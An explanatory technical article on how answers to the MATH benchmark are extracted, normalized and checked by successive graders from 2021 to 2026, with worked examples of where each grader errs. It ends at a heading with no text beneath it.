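# How answers to the MATH benchmark are checked and scored

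## The original checker of 2021: find the box, compare the text

Researchers use MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems, to measure how well language models do mathematics. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues took the problems from American high-school contests, such as the AMC 10, the AMC 12 and the AIME, and divided them into 7,500 for training and 5,000 for testing (*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, 2021). The problems cover seven subjects (Prealgebra, Algebra, Number Theory, Counting and Probability, Geometry, Intermediate Algebra and Precalculus) and five levels of difficulty. The first few questions of an AMC 8 paper are often Level 1, and AIME questions are Level 5. Of the test problems, 1,324 are Level 5.

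Every problem comes with a worked solution in LaTeX, the usual typesetting language for mathematics. The final answer is inside the command `\boxed{}`, which prints a frame around its contents. After a model writes a reply to the problem, a program looks for the final answer in the reply, compares it with the answer in the worked solution, and marks it right or wrong, without a person reading the reply. A MATH score is the percentage of answers that the program marks right, so it depends on the program as well as the model.

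The language models of 2021 scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students, who each had an hour to solve 20 of the problems without a calculator, got between 8 and 18 right.

### What a grader does

The *reference answer* is the correct final answer stored with a problem. A *boxed answer* is a final answer inside `\boxed{}`. The *grader* is the whole marking procedure, which has three steps. *Extraction* finds the final answer in the model's full output. *Normalization* rewrites an answer by fixed text rules to remove trivial formatting differences. The *equivalence test* then checks whether the extracted answer equals the reference answer.

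Graders make two kinds of error. A *false negative* is a correct answer marked wrong, and a *false positive* is a wrong answer marked right. Comparing text can cause both, because different expressions can be equivalent and identical ones can stand for different mathematical concepts. *MARIO Eval* (2024), the paper behind a later grading toolkit, makes both points.

How much these errors matter depends on how good the model is. Suppose a model truly answers a share *p* of the problems correctly, and the grader rejects a share *n* of the correct answers and accepts a share *f* of the wrong ones. The reported score is then

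score = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten and never accepts a wrong one, a model with a true accuracy of 6% scores 5.4%, and hardly anyone would notice the difference. A model with a true accuracy of 90% scores 81%, losing fifteen times as many points. A grader that was good enough for the models of 2021 could therefore be a poor one for later models.

Comparing final answers cannot detect faulty reasoning that leads to a right answer. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example in which their largest GPT-2 model had to find the minimum of (a² + b²)/(a − b) for positive numbers a > b with ab = 8. The model wrote a string of invalid inequalities and ended with 8 in a box. That answer is correct, because when ab = 8 the expression equals (a − b) + 16/(a − b), which has a minimum of 8 at a − b = 4. A grader that marks this output right is therefore correct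 by its own standard, even though the reasoning is invalid.

### Exact match and the house style

Hendrycks and colleagues chose to score answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if, after normalization, it matches the reference answer character for character. Research on text generation often relied on scores such as BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a generated text shares with a reference text. Such scores suit translation, where a nearly correct output is still useful, but they suit mathematics badly because a wrong answer can differ from the correct one by a single minus sign. Hendrycks and colleagues also saw an advantage over benchmarks built on formal proof, which need theorem-proving software to check a result.

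Exact match works only if each answer has one accepted spelling. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore imposed a house style on the reference answers:

- Probabilities are simplified fractions.
- Fractions inside a matrix take the form `x/y`, and all others the form `\frac{x}{y}`.
- Coefficients have no multiplication sign, so `5x` and never `5*x`.
- Variables appear in alphabetical order.
- Polynomials run from the highest power down.

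The paper also described some leeway in how models could write their answers. Units were optional, spaces did not matter, and common ways of writing the same number (0.5 and 1/2, or 0.1 and .1) counted as equal.

The reference answers follow the house style, so a model has to learn that style to match them reliably. In the original experiments, the models saw examples of it. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their GPT-2 models on the training problems, which follow the same conventions, and when they ran GPT-3 without fine-tuning, they showed it eight problems with correct answers before each question. By default, they also prompted for only the final answer, without a solution. Strict matching probably rejected few correct answers under those conditions. It is more likely to reject them when a model has never seen the conventions and writes `x = 0.25` at the end of a page of working.

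### The code, step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues released evaluation code with the dataset, and other projects reused it widely. Hugging Face's *Metric Card for Competition MATH*, for instance, documents a scoring function that depends on a package named `math_equivalence`. Many projects pasted the code into their own. ByteDance's *math_utils.py* is a full copy that came from the 2021 code by way of lm-evaluation-harness, EleutherAI's open-source program for running language models on many benchmarks. Another full copy is *util.py*, which a user uploaded to Hugging Face's model-sharing site. The two copies apply the same normalization rules in the same order.

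The checker first extracts the answer from the output. The code in *util.py* searches for the last `\boxed`, or the last `\fbox`, a similar command, if there is no `\boxed`. It then finds the end of the box by counting braces, adding one at each opening brace and subtracting one at each closing brace until the count returns to zero. For `\boxed{\frac{1}{2}}`, the count runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Stopping at the first closing brace would yield only `\frac{1`, because the answer itself contains braces.

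If the output has no box, or the braces never close, extraction returns nothing and the answer is marked wrong, even if the output clearly gives the right answer. The reference answer also has to be extracted from the box in its solution, because the dataset has no separate field for it. TensorFlow's catalogue entry for the dataset, *competition math*, lists only a problem, a level, a type and a solution for each item.

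Both answers then go through normalization, which applies these rules in order:

1. Delete line breaks and `\!`, a LaTeX command that tightens spacing.
2. Replace each double backslash with a single one.
3. Turn `\tfrac` and `\dfrac`, which only change the size of a fraction, into `\frac`.
4. Delete `\left` and `\right`, which only change the size of brackets.
5. Delete degree signs and escaped dollar signs.
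6. Cut off everything from `\text{ ` onwards, on the assumption that a unit follows.
7. Delete percent signs.
8. Put a zero before a bare decimal point, so that `.1` becomes `0.1`.
9. If there is exactly one equals sign, with at most two characters before it, keep only what comes after it. This turns `k = 7` into `7`.
10. Add missing braces after a root, so that `\sqrt3` becomes `\sqrt{3}`.
11. Delete spaces.
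12. Add missing braces after a fraction command, so that `\frac12` becomes `\frac{1}{2}`.
13. If the whole answer is now `0.5`, replace it with `\frac{1}{2}`.
14. If the whole answer is one integer over another, as in `3/4`, rewrite it as `\frac{3}{4}`.

The equivalence test is a single line, `return ss1 == ss2`, where the two names stand for the normalized strings. If normalization crashes, ByteDance's copy compares the raw strings instead. No step calculates anything. (Later graders add symbolic algebra for that purpose.)

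Rule 13 accepts `0.5` for one half because somebody typed in that one case by hand. There is no such rule for `0.25`, `0.75` or even `0.50`. If the reference answer is `-\frac{1}{2}`, both `-1/2` and `-0.5` fail. Rule 14 turns `-1/2` into `\frac{-1}{2}`, with the minus sign inside the fraction, and rule 13 doesn't convert `-0.5` because it matches only `0.5`.

### Do the rules cover nearly all equivalent forms?

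Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that their rules cover "nearly all" the ways two answers can be equivalent in practice. They gave no count to support this claim, and it seems optimistic given the code.

The paper accepts the factors of a polynomial in any order, and gives 4(x + 1)(x − 1) and 4(x − 1)(x + 1) as an example of equivalent answers. But none of the fourteen rules reorders factors, so plain string comparison marks the second expression wrong if the first is the reference answer. AG2's documentation for *autogen.math_utils.is_equiv*, another copy credited to the original repository, lists units, fractions, square roots and superfluous LaTeX as the formatting differences the function handles, but not factor order. A step for factors may have existed in 2021 and never reached these copies, but the simpler explanation is that the paper describes a tolerance the released code did not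 have.

Other promised equivalences hold only in some cases. The checker ignores units if the model writes `5\text{ cm}`, with a space after the opening brace. If the model writes `5\text{cm}` or `5 cm`, the unit stays and the match fails. The code relies on the space because, according to one of its comments, `\text{` followed by a space only introduced units in the validation data. A fraction written with a slash matches its `\frac` form only if both parts are integers, so `\pi/2` does not match `\frac{\pi}{2}`. The code does not remove commas, so `10000` does not match `10,000`. It also does not convert answers to the house style, so `5*x` does not match `5x`, and `2+x` does not match `x+2`.

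These are all false negatives, the kind of error a checker that compares strings will mostly make. But deleting text can also make different answers match. Rule 9 reduces both `x=3` and `y=3` to `3`, so if a problem asks for the equation of a horizontal line, the checker can accept a vertical one. Rule 6 likewise makes 12 centimetres match 12 miles. These false positives require a particular wrong answer to a particular kind of question, so I expect them to be much rarer than correct answers rejected for how they are written, though the paper gives no figure for either.

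Copying has also changed the checker. ByteDance's version takes the first box in the model's output but still takes the last box in the reference solution. The original and ByteDance's version therefore give different marks to a model that boxes an intermediate result and then the final one. In *util.py*, the line with the original string comparison is disabled, and the working line accepts an answer if the strings match or a numerical test, `math_equal`, finds them equal. EvalScope, another evaluation program, also lists numeric equivalence checking for this benchmark on its *competition math* settings page.

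The change in *util.py* introduced a bug. When normalization crashes, the code runs `math_equal(str1,str1)`, which compares one answer with itself. An answer such as `\pi/2` triggers this because rule 14 tries to read `\pi` as an integer, and this copy does not catch the resulting error. If `math_equal` treats identical inputs as equal, `\pi/2` is then marked correct for every problem in the dataset. ByteDance's copy catches the error and leaves the answer unchanged.

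### Five test answers

Five pairs of answers help compare this checker with its successors. The verdicts come from the string comparison and assume that the model put its answer in a box.

| | Model's answer | Reference answer | Verdict | Type of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | `0.25` | `\frac{1}{4}` | wrong | false negative |
| (b) | `\frac{2}{4}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | wrong | false negative |
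| (c) | `\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}` | `\frac{\sqrt{3}}{3}` | wrong | false negative |
| (d) | `x+y+z=0` | `2x+4y+z-19=0` | wrong | correct rejection |
| (e) | a column vector | the same vector, typed identically | right | correct acceptance |

Answers (a), (b) and (c) each have the same value as the reference answer, and normalization changes none of the six strings. Answer (b) is the most debatable, since a teacher who insists on lowest terms would also reject it and the house style requires simplified fractions for probabilities. It counts as a false negative here because its value is right.

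In (d) the model gives the wrong plane, and the checker rejects the answer because the strings differ. Without the two-character limit in rule 9, the rule would delete everything before the equals sign in both equations, and the checker would compare 0 with 0 and accept the wrong plane.

The checker still handles answer (e) correctly because it changes both strings in the same way. Rule 2 damages the vector by replacing the double backslash that LaTeX uses to separate rows with a single one. This is harmless as long as the checker only compares characters, but software that tried to read the string as mathematics could fail.

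## Symbolic algebra enters the grader, 2022 to 2023

The 2021 checker could only compare characters. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, replaced it with a grader that also does algebra. They needed it for Minerva, a family of Google language models trained on a large amount of mathematical text but not specifically on MATH. Minerva had therefore not learned the format of the reference answers, and it wrote out its working before each answer. The largest Minerva model scored 33.6%, compared with 6.9% for the best previously published result.

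The new grader changed all three steps: extraction, normalization and the equivalence test.

### A fixed sentence instead of a box

Before each problem, Minerva received the same four worked examples from the training set. Each example ended in the same form, such as "Final Answer: The final answer is $24$. I hope it is correct." Minerva usually ended its own solutions the same way, because language models tend to continue patterns in their input. The grader extracted the text between "The final answer is" and "I hope it is correct".

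The example solutions in the prompt also contained boxed answers, but the grader ignored them. A model that boxes a correct answer but leaves out the sentence shown in those examples therefore gets no credit. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes an output ending in `\boxed{5}` cars, from which a grader of this type extracted nothing. Lewkowycz and colleagues also limited the models to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a longer solution was cut off before it reached the sentence.

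### New normalization rules

The grader then normalized both answers, in this order:

1. Keep only what follows the last equals sign.
2. Delete `an ` and `a ` (each with its space), escaped dollar signs and all remaining spaces, and turn `\text{and}` into a comma.
3. Delete 42 fixed strings. Of these, 26 are words or abbreviations, such as `inches`, `ft`, `cm`, `dollars` and `students`.
4. If part of the answer is between dollar signs, keep only that part. Then remove the commands `\text`, `\textbf`, `\overline` and `\boxed`, but keep their contents.
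5. Add missing braces after `\frac` and `\sqrt`.
6. Delete any remaining dollar signs, and delete commas if everything else is a digit.

Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote these rules after reading reference answers and outputs from Minerva and from davinci-002, an OpenAI model. That explains some odd entries in the list of deletions, which includes `sue` and `childrentickets`. (The second has no space because rule 2 has already removed it.)

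The rules fixed several false negatives of the 2021 checker. `5 cm` and `5\text{cm}` both become `5`, and `10,000` becomes `10000`. An answer such as `\cos\theta = \frac{1}{2}` now loses its left-hand side, which was too long for the old rule. But the new rules remove only the units on their list. They reduce `\text{ miles}` to `miles`, whereas the old checker removed any unit that followed `\text{ `.

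### Side effects of deleting text

Deleting `ft` removes the unit feet from an answer, but it also removes the last two letters of `\left`, the command that sizes an opening bracket, leaving `\le`, the LaTeX command for "less than or equal to". A reference answer such as `\left(3,\frac{\pi}{2}\right)` then starts with an inequality sign with nothing before it. If the model also writes `\left`, both strings change in the same way and still match as text, but if it writes plain brackets, they no longer match, although the 2021 checker would have accepted the answer.

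Rule 1 causes false positives. The equation of a plane usually ends in `=0`, and the rule deletes everything before the zero, so the grader accepts any plane if both the submitted and correct equations end in `=0`. In test answer (d), the wrong plane `x+y+z=0` and the correct plane `2x+4y+z-19=0` both become `0`, and the grader marks the wrong one right. Hugging Face also found the correct equation reduced to `0` and listed this among the problems of reading answers with SymPy, but the rule deletes the equation before SymPy receives the string.

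Two other rules can change the value of an answer:

- **Deleting `a `.** This rule is meant for the English article, but it also deletes a variable named *a* when a space follows. The reference answer `3a + 2` becomes `3+2`, so the grader accepts `5` and rejects `3a+2` typed without spaces.
- **Removing `\overline`.** In a repeating decimal, the line over a digit carries meaning. `0.\overline{3}` equals one third, but the rule turns it into `0.3`. The grader then accepts three tenths and rejects `\frac{1}{3}`.

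Lewkowycz and colleagues wrote that they had been especially careful to avoid changes to the reference answers that might produce false positives, but these still occurred. They arise only with particular kinds of answer, and the paper gives no count of them.

The rules remained in use after Minerva. lm-evaluation-harness has a copy, and NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.environments.dapo_math_verifier* contains the same function, including the cut at the equals sign, in a library for training models by reinforcement learning. If the training problems include plane equations, a false positive can reward the model for a wrong equation, as well as inflate its score.

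### Subtract, simplify and look for zero

The equivalence test uses SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. SymPy's function `parse_latex` turns each normalized string into a mathematical expression. The grader subtracts one expression from the other, applies SymPy's `simplify` function, and accepts the answer if the result is zero. For test answer (c), the calculation is

1/√3 − √3/3 = √3/3 − √3/3 = 0.

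Lewkowycz and colleagues use the same pair to explain why they added SymPy. If `simplify` takes longer than five seconds, the grader marks the answer wrong, so it could in principle reject an answer on a slow computer that it would accept on a fast one.

A nonzero result does not prove that two answers differ. Hugging Face found that the test failed to match 7√0.5 with 7√(1/2) because it did not evaluate them numerically. It also rejected 0.333333 for 1/3, which is easier to defend because the two numbers are not exactly equal.

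Lewkowycz and colleagues scored the same outputs with and without SymPy to measure how much it contributed. In the "majority" rows, the model attempted each problem many times and only its most common final answer was scored.

| | Text comparison only (%) | With SymPy (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva 8B | 13.3 | 14.1 | 0.8 |
| Minerva 8B, majority | 24.6 | 25.4 | 0.8 |
| Minerva 62B | 26.5 | 27.6 | 1.1 |
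| Minerva 62B, majority | 42.2 | 43.4 | 1.2 |
| davinci-002 | 18.7 | 19.1 | 0.4 |

A gain of 1.1 points is about 55 of the 5,000 test problems, or about 4% of the answers that the full grader accepted from Minerva 62B. If the same share held for a model scoring 90%, SymPy would add about 3.6 points. davinci-002 gained less than half as much as Minerva 62B, so adding SymPy slightly changes the gap between their scores.

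The table doesn't show the full effect of replacing the 2021 checker, because both columns use the new extraction and normalization. It also doesn't show how many of the extra acceptances were correct. The false positives from plane equations are in both columns, since `0` matches `0` with or without SymPy.

### OpenAI's stricter grader of 2023

In 2023 OpenAI released another grader with PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 human judgements on single steps of model-written solutions. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) collected the judgements for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which compares models trained on them to score solutions with models trained on final answers alone. The grader checked the final answers and helped choose which solutions people would label, because the researchers mainly wanted convincing solutions with wrong answers.

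OpenAI designed the grader to be conservative, accepting that it would sometimes reject a correct answer. *Math Grader*, a documented copy of the code, shows the order of its checks:

1. Normalize both answers with rules based on those of 2021, and accept if the strings match.
2. Normalize them again with broader rules, which remove common units and turn LaTeX into plain text (`\frac{1}{4}` becomes `1/4`). Accept if the strings match now.
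3. If the answer is a tuple or an interval, split it at the commas. The brackets and the number of elements must agree, and the grader compares the elements in order.
4. If both elements are plain fractions of integers, accept only identical text.
5. If one element is an integer and the other is not, reject.
6. Otherwise subtract and simplify with SymPy, and accept if the result is zero.

Because of the first check, the grader accepts every answer that text comparison under those rules would accept, and SymPy can only add to these. Splitting lets the grader accept `(0.25,1)` for `(\frac{1}{4},1)` but reject `(2,5)` for `[2,5)`, which includes its left endpoint. The grader also rejects a list of solutions given in a different order from the reference answer.

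Because of the fourth check, this grader rejects test answer (b), `\frac{2}{4}`, while Minerva's accepts it. Minerva's grader subtracts one half from two quarters and gets zero. OpenAI's grader detects that both answers are plain fractions, compares `2/4` with `1/2` as text and never calls SymPy. According to a comment in the code, unreduced fractions should not count as correct. The check relies on the reference answer being in lowest terms, since it doesn't reduce fractions itself. It covers only fractions of integers, so `\frac{2\pi}{4}` still passes when the reference answer is `\frac{\pi}{2}`.

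The grader rejects (b) by design, but this is still a false negative under the equal-value standard used for the five test answers.

The integer check similarly rejects `\frac{6}{2}` when the reference answer is 3 and `2^{10}` when it is 1024. The documentation also rules out decimal equivalents of integers, but the second normalization turns `3.0` into `3`, so that answer passes.

### When the grader refuses to calculate

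Some expressions can make SymPy fail or run for a very long time. OpenAI's grader therefore does not use SymPy on a pair of answers that contains more than two different unknown letters, or certain kinds of exponent, such as one with two or more digits. In these cases, it marks the answer wrong unless the text matches.

The letter count ignores the names `sqrt` and `frac` but includes the letters of every other name. The number π, spelled `pi`, uses up both permitted letters, so adding `r` exceeds the limit. The grader then compares `\pi r` with `r\pi` as text and rejects it because the two differ. The names `sin` and `log` have three letters each, so the grader also compares answers containing them as text.

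The limit also applies to test answer (d), because a plane equation contains *x*, *y* and *z*. OpenAI's grader correctly rejects the wrong plane, but it would also reject the correct equation with all its signs reversed, because it accepts only an equation written in the expected form. Minerva's grader accepts nearly every plane.

False negatives of this kind affected which solutions Lightman and colleagues labelled. In the second, much larger phase of their project, they were looking for solutions with wrong answers, but they report that 13.2% of those labelled ended in a correct one. They had inserted some of these deliberately, and others came from grading errors, but they do not report how many came from each.

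### The five test answers again

The table gives the verdicts of all three graders. For Minerva's, it assumes that the model wrote the required final sentence.

| | Model's answer | Reference answer | 2021 checker | Minerva | PRM800K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | `0.25` | `\frac{1}{4}` | wrong | right | right |
| (b) | `\frac{2}{4}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | wrong | right | wrong |
| (c) | `\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}` | `\frac{\sqrt{3}}{3}` | wrong | right | right |
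| (d) | `x+y+z=0` | `2x+4y+z-19=0` | wrong | right (false positive) | wrong |
| (e) | a column vector | the same vector, typed identically | right | not settled | right |

Answer (e), the vector, is the easiest for a person to grade, but Minerva's verdict on it is the hardest to determine. The paper does not specify whether identical text was enough for acceptance or whether SymPy also had to parse it. If SymPy had to parse it, the grader could have rejected a vector identical to the reference answer. Hugging Face found that a grader of this type returned nothing for a matrix and did not recognize two equal matrices as equal.

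The version of SymPy also matters because its LaTeX parser is experimental and will almost certainly change its behaviour between releases, according to *Parsing*, a page of the library's documentation. The parser can read only part of an expression without warning, returning `x` for `x -`. Newer versions offer a second parser, called Lark, which has had its own trouble with brackets. In *Lark-based LaTeX parser*, Channappanavar reported to the SymPy mailing list that it misread `\left` as `\le`. Minerva's rules create the same confusion by deleting `ft`.

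Such changes don't affect most of the other verdicts. Both graders' verdicts on (d) hold in any version, because Minerva's grader compares 0 with 0 and OpenAI's does no calculation. OpenAI's grader also decides (b) and (e) by text alone. SymPy is needed for both graders' verdicts on (a) and (c) and for Minerva's on (b), but only to handle ordinary fractions, roots and decimals. Answer (a) mixes a decimal with an exact fraction, so its verdicts also require the installed version to treat the resulting zero as equal to the integer 0. OpenAI's grader is generally less exposed to such changes because it converts LaTeX to plain text first and then uses SymPy's ordinary parser.

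### Where MATH-500 comes from

MATH-500, on which many later scores are reported, came out of the same project. Lightman and colleagues were collecting labels on several solutions to each training problem and worried that their models would overfit to the 7,500 problems available. So they moved 4,500 of the 5,000 test problems into the training set and kept the other 500 for evaluation. They chose the 500 uniformly at random and found that the mix of subjects and difficulty resembled that of the full test set.

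The smaller set takes less compute to run but gives less precise scores. Each problem is worth 0.2 points. The best result in the paper was 78.2%, from a system that generated 1,860 solutions per problem and picked the one its scoring model rated highest. At that accuracy, the random choice of 500 problems alone gives a 95% margin of about 3.6 points either way. SymPy's gain of about one point would be five or six problems. The margin makes small differences between separately published scores hard to interpret, though a grading error can still be detected when two graders mark the same outputs.

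The split also limits which scores are comparable. The 12,000 problems in the PRM800K training set include nine tenths of the original test set, so a model trained on all of them can be fairly tested only on the remaining 500 test problems.

### Right answers with faulty reasoning

All these graders ignore the working. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimated how much this matters by reading solutions from Minerva 62B to 100 random problems, 20 from each difficulty level. Among solutions with a correct final answer, they estimated that 8% contained incorrect or incomplete reasoning. By level, the estimates were:

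| Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 5% | 10% | under 5% | 15% | 30% |

The samples are small. The percentages are all consistent with about 20 correct answers per level. If so, the Level 5 figure is 6 out of 20, with a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 54%. The rise with difficulty is plausible, but the rate at Level 5 is very uncertain.

Generating more solutions makes it more likely that a problem is counted as solved through faulty reasoning if one correct answer is enough. With 256 attempts per problem, Minerva 62B reached the correct answer at least once on 84.5% of problems. Lewkowycz and colleagues inspected cases in which only one attempt was right and the majority vote was wrong. They estimated that 30% of those correct answers came from faulty reasoning, and that the model had solved at least 68% of the problems with sound reasoning.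 A better equivalence test would not change these estimates, because the final answers were correct.

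## Language models as graders, from 2024

Minerva's grader looked for a set closing sentence, which the model picked up from worked examples in the prompt. That suited a *base model*, which has learned only to continue text. By 2024 researchers were mostly scoring chat models, which developers train further to follow instructions, and they often gave them problems without examples (a *zero-shot* prompt). A model prompted this way ends its reply in its own words, and a grader like Minerva's extracts nothing.

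In 2024, OpenAI released *simple-evals*, a small program that shows how it obtains its published scores. The documentation describes prompts with examples as a leftover from testing base models and models that followed instructions poorly. OpenAI chose short zero-shot instructions because it considers them closer to how people use the models.

A zero-shot prompt has to describe the answer format in words, and the model may ignore the description. Most models learn in training to box their final answers, and NVIDIA's *Math (natural language)* warns that many still do so when the prompt requests another format. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), the prompt told Qwen3-8B, a Chinese open-weight model, to finish with a line starting "Answer:". A grader that looked only for that line gave the model 18.55% on MATH-500. When the grader also looked for a box, the same outputs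 scored 78.15%, with no change to the way it compared answers.

One remedy is to have a language model extract the answer. *From Next-Token to Mathematics* (2024), which uses a different set of problems from MATH, first extracts answers with text rules, then has Llama 3 70B reread every reply marked wrong. This greatly reduced false negatives for a handful of models and gave credit to wrong replies in only a few cases. OpenAI instead used a language model to check whether an answer is equivalent to the reference answer.

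### OpenAI's yes-or-no question

OpenAI's *update readme and evals for gpt-4o*, a May 2024 revision of simple-evals, extracts an answer by finding the word "Answer", in any capitalization, followed by a colon, and taking the rest of the line. It then sends the extracted answer and the reference answer to a GPT-4 model, `gpt-4-turbo-preview`, which must reply with only "Yes" or "No". The code ignores capitalization and surrounding spaces in the reply, but counts anything other than "yes" as a rejection, including "Yes." with a full stop.

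Extraction is still fragile. If a model writes `**Answer**: 5`, with the word in bold, the pattern fails because it allows only spaces between "Answer" and the colon.

The instruction to the GPT-4 model is to judge whether two expressions are equivalent and to "only perform trivial simplifications". Eight worked examples show what that means:

| Expression 1 | Expression 2 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
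| 2x + 3 | 3 + 2x | yes |
| 3/2 | 1.5 | yes |
| x² + 2x + 1 | y² + 2y + 1 | no |
| x² + 2x + 1 | (x + 1)² | yes |
| 3245/5 | 649 | no |
| 2/(−3) | −2/3 | yes |
| 72 degrees | 72 | yes |
| 64 | 64 square feet | yes |

The 2021 checker would reject all eight pairs. The new prompt accepts six, including the last two, where it allows one answer to omit the unit.

The fifth pair is 3245/5 and 649. The prompt includes a note that they are equal, but the GPT-4 model must still answer no because the division is not a trivial simplification. OpenAI gives no further reason. It may consider a problem unfinished if a division is left undone, or it may want to avoid relying on the arithmetic of a language model that has to reply in one word. OpenAI's rule-based grader of 2023 also rejects this pair, while Minerva's accepts it.

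The examples do not add up to a rule. Expanding (x + 1)² counts as trivial, but dividing by 5 does not. For two of the five test answers, the prompt leaves the verdict to the GPT-4 model:

| | Model's answer | Reference answer | Verdict under the prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | `0.25` | `\frac{1}{4}` | right | same kind of pair as 3/2 and 1.5 |
| (b) | `\frac{2}{4}` | `\frac{1}{2}` | undecided | needs a division, though a very easy one |
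| (c) | `\frac{1}{\sqrt{3}}` | `\frac{\sqrt{3}}{3}` | undecided | no example has a root in a denominator |
| (d) | `x+y+z=0` | `2x+4y+z-19=0` | wrong | the planes differ |
| (e) | a column vector | the same vector, typed identically | right | nothing to simplify |

I expect a GPT-4 model to accept (b), and probably (c), but another model could decide differently with the same prompt. This matters because other evaluators have reused the prompt. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* reprints it in full and, for the 2025 AIME, uses it with Llama 3.3 70B as a backup to a SymPy script, so the grader differs from OpenAI's even though the prompt is the same.

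The prompt also leaves out the problem. If the task is to factor x² + 2x + 1, a model can repeat the polynomial unchanged, and the grader should accept that answer, going by the fourth example. SymPy would also accept it, because the difference between the two forms is zero. NVIDIA's model-based grader compares the answers in the context of the problem, so it could detect that the polynomial hasn't been factored.

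### MARIO Eval: decide the type first

*MARIO Eval*, released in April 2024 by Zhang, Li and Fan, starts from the idea that the right way to compare answers depends on their type. For example, `6,-2` and `-2,6` are the same answer if a problem asks for all possible values of *b*, but different answers if it asks for coordinates. The toolkit distinguishes ten types (real numbers, complex numbers, sets, intervals, vectors, matrices, expressions, functions, equations and inequalities) and puts everything else in an eleventh category.

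It grades an answer in up to four steps:

1. Text rules guess the type from the two answers. A string that opens a LaTeX matrix, for example, is a matrix.
2. A function for that type compares the answers, using SymPy where needed. Functions for compound types, such as vectors, break the answers into parts and compare those. If they match, grading stops here.
3. If they do not match, or the code crashes, a language model reads the problem and the reference answer and chooses the type again. The comparison then runs a second time.
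4. If the second comparison crashes, the language model judges equivalence directly. If it runs and finds a difference, the rejection stands.

Steps 3 and 4 are optional. They can accept a correct answer that the rules rejected, but they can't remove a false positive, because the language model doesn't check answers that the rules have accepted.

Typed comparison also makes the toolkit more tolerant of decimals. In one of its examples, the reference answer is (√2, 7π/4, −6) and the model wrote (1.4142135623730951, 5.497787143782138, −6). The human annotators and the toolkit both marked this correct, although the first two coordinates are approximations.

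To measure accuracy, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a DeepSeek-Math model on the MATH training problems, collected its answers to the 5,000 test problems and checked them by hand. They counted how often each grader agreed with the human verdict. The language model used as a grader was GPT-3.5 Turbo. The last column gives the approximate number of problems each percentage represents.

| Grader | Agreement with people (%) | Wrong verdicts in 5,000 |
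|---|---|---|
| Toolkit from the ToRA project | 86.08 | 695 |
| Toolkit from DeepSeek-Math | 86.46 | 675 |
| Original MATH code | 92.51 | 375 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo alone | 95.03 | 250 |
| MARIO Eval, no language model | 97.23 | 140 |
| MARIO Eval, language model chooses type | 97.88 | 105 |
| MARIO Eval, language model also judges equivalence | 98.59 | 70 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo alone was more accurate than all three older graders but less accurate than MARIO Eval's rules alone. Combining the rules with GPT-3.5 Turbo was the most accurate. The choice of language model also affected accuracy. With Alibaba's Qwen-Max in place of GPT-3.5 Turbo, agreement was 97.65%.

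Surprisingly, the original code did better than the two newer toolkits, but the test probably favoured it because the fine-tuned model had learned MATH's answer style. The original code would have more trouble with a chat model's answers. The same team also built MARIO Eval and made the human annotations, and the table does not separate false negatives from false positives. So the 98.59% result is good evidence that the combination works on these outputs, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate on other models' outputs.

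### Three scores for one output

Two evaluation projects score each answer in three ways, with text rules, SymPy and a language model, to show how the score changes with the equivalence test. OpenAI's program and MARIO Eval don't provide this comparison.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, runs an evaluation called *MATH Level 5*. It uses only the Level 5 test problems, which Epoch AI chose because models still got more than a few of them wrong. Each answer is scored in three ways. The first uses text rules, which treat `\frac1b` and `\frac{1}{b}` as the same answer. The second uses SymPy, which also matches 5/2 with 2.5. For the third, Google's `gemini-1.5-flash-002` judges whether the answer matches the reference answer. Epoch AI plots this third score unless otherwise noted.

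All three depend on the same extraction step. The prompt twice asks for a final line of the form "ANSWER:" and adds that a box is unnecessary. A reply without that line gets no points, however clear its answer is. The language model grader can therefore correct mistakes in comparing two answers, but it cannot give credit to a reply that boxes its answer instead of using the requested line. Extraction is often the larger problem. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026), which used boxed answers for MATH, found that most failures came from missing boxes rather than the symbolic parser.

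The second project is Inspect Evals, a collection of benchmarks for Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). UK AISI's *MATH* describes its three scorers. The two rule-based scorers follow code in lm-evaluation-harness. The text scorer follows that project's version of the 2021 checker, and the SymPy scorer follows its version of Minerva's checker. The zero-shot prompt follows simple-evals. The problems now come from a copy called MATH-lighteval, because Hugging Face stopped hosting the original dataset after a copyright notice from The Art of Problem Solving.

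On 4 May 2026 the Inspect Evals maintainers corrected two of the three steps of grading. They fixed how the normalization rules handle single dollar signs and a backslash followed by a space, and they made the program better at finding the final "yes" or "no" in the grader's reply. An early tutorial by UK AISI shows why the second fix was useful. Its code accepted an answer only if the grader's whole reply was "yes", and unlike OpenAI's code it did not trim spaces. If the grader had explained its verdict before giving it, the code would have marked every correct answer wrong. The changelog does not include the fixes' effect on scores, so a result from Inspect Evals needs a version number.

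That tutorial code also made the model under test grade its own answers. Comparing two models this way also compares two graders, and a weak model may lose points both for solving problems badly and for misjudging its correct answers. Inspect Evals lets users name a separate grader. However, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the general scorers that use a language model in the current version of Inspect still use the model under test unless the user names another.

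Inspect can also run scorers in sequence, starting with those that need the least compute, and stop as soon as one accepts the answer. This saves calls to a language model, but UK AISI warns that it assumes the earlier scorers produce no false positives. Minerva's rules produce one by accepting the wrong plane in test answer (d), so the language model never checks that answer. A MATH-500 grader from Hazy Research, a Stanford group, instead uses a language model first and falls back on extraction and text rules if that check fails.

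### Published scores against reruns

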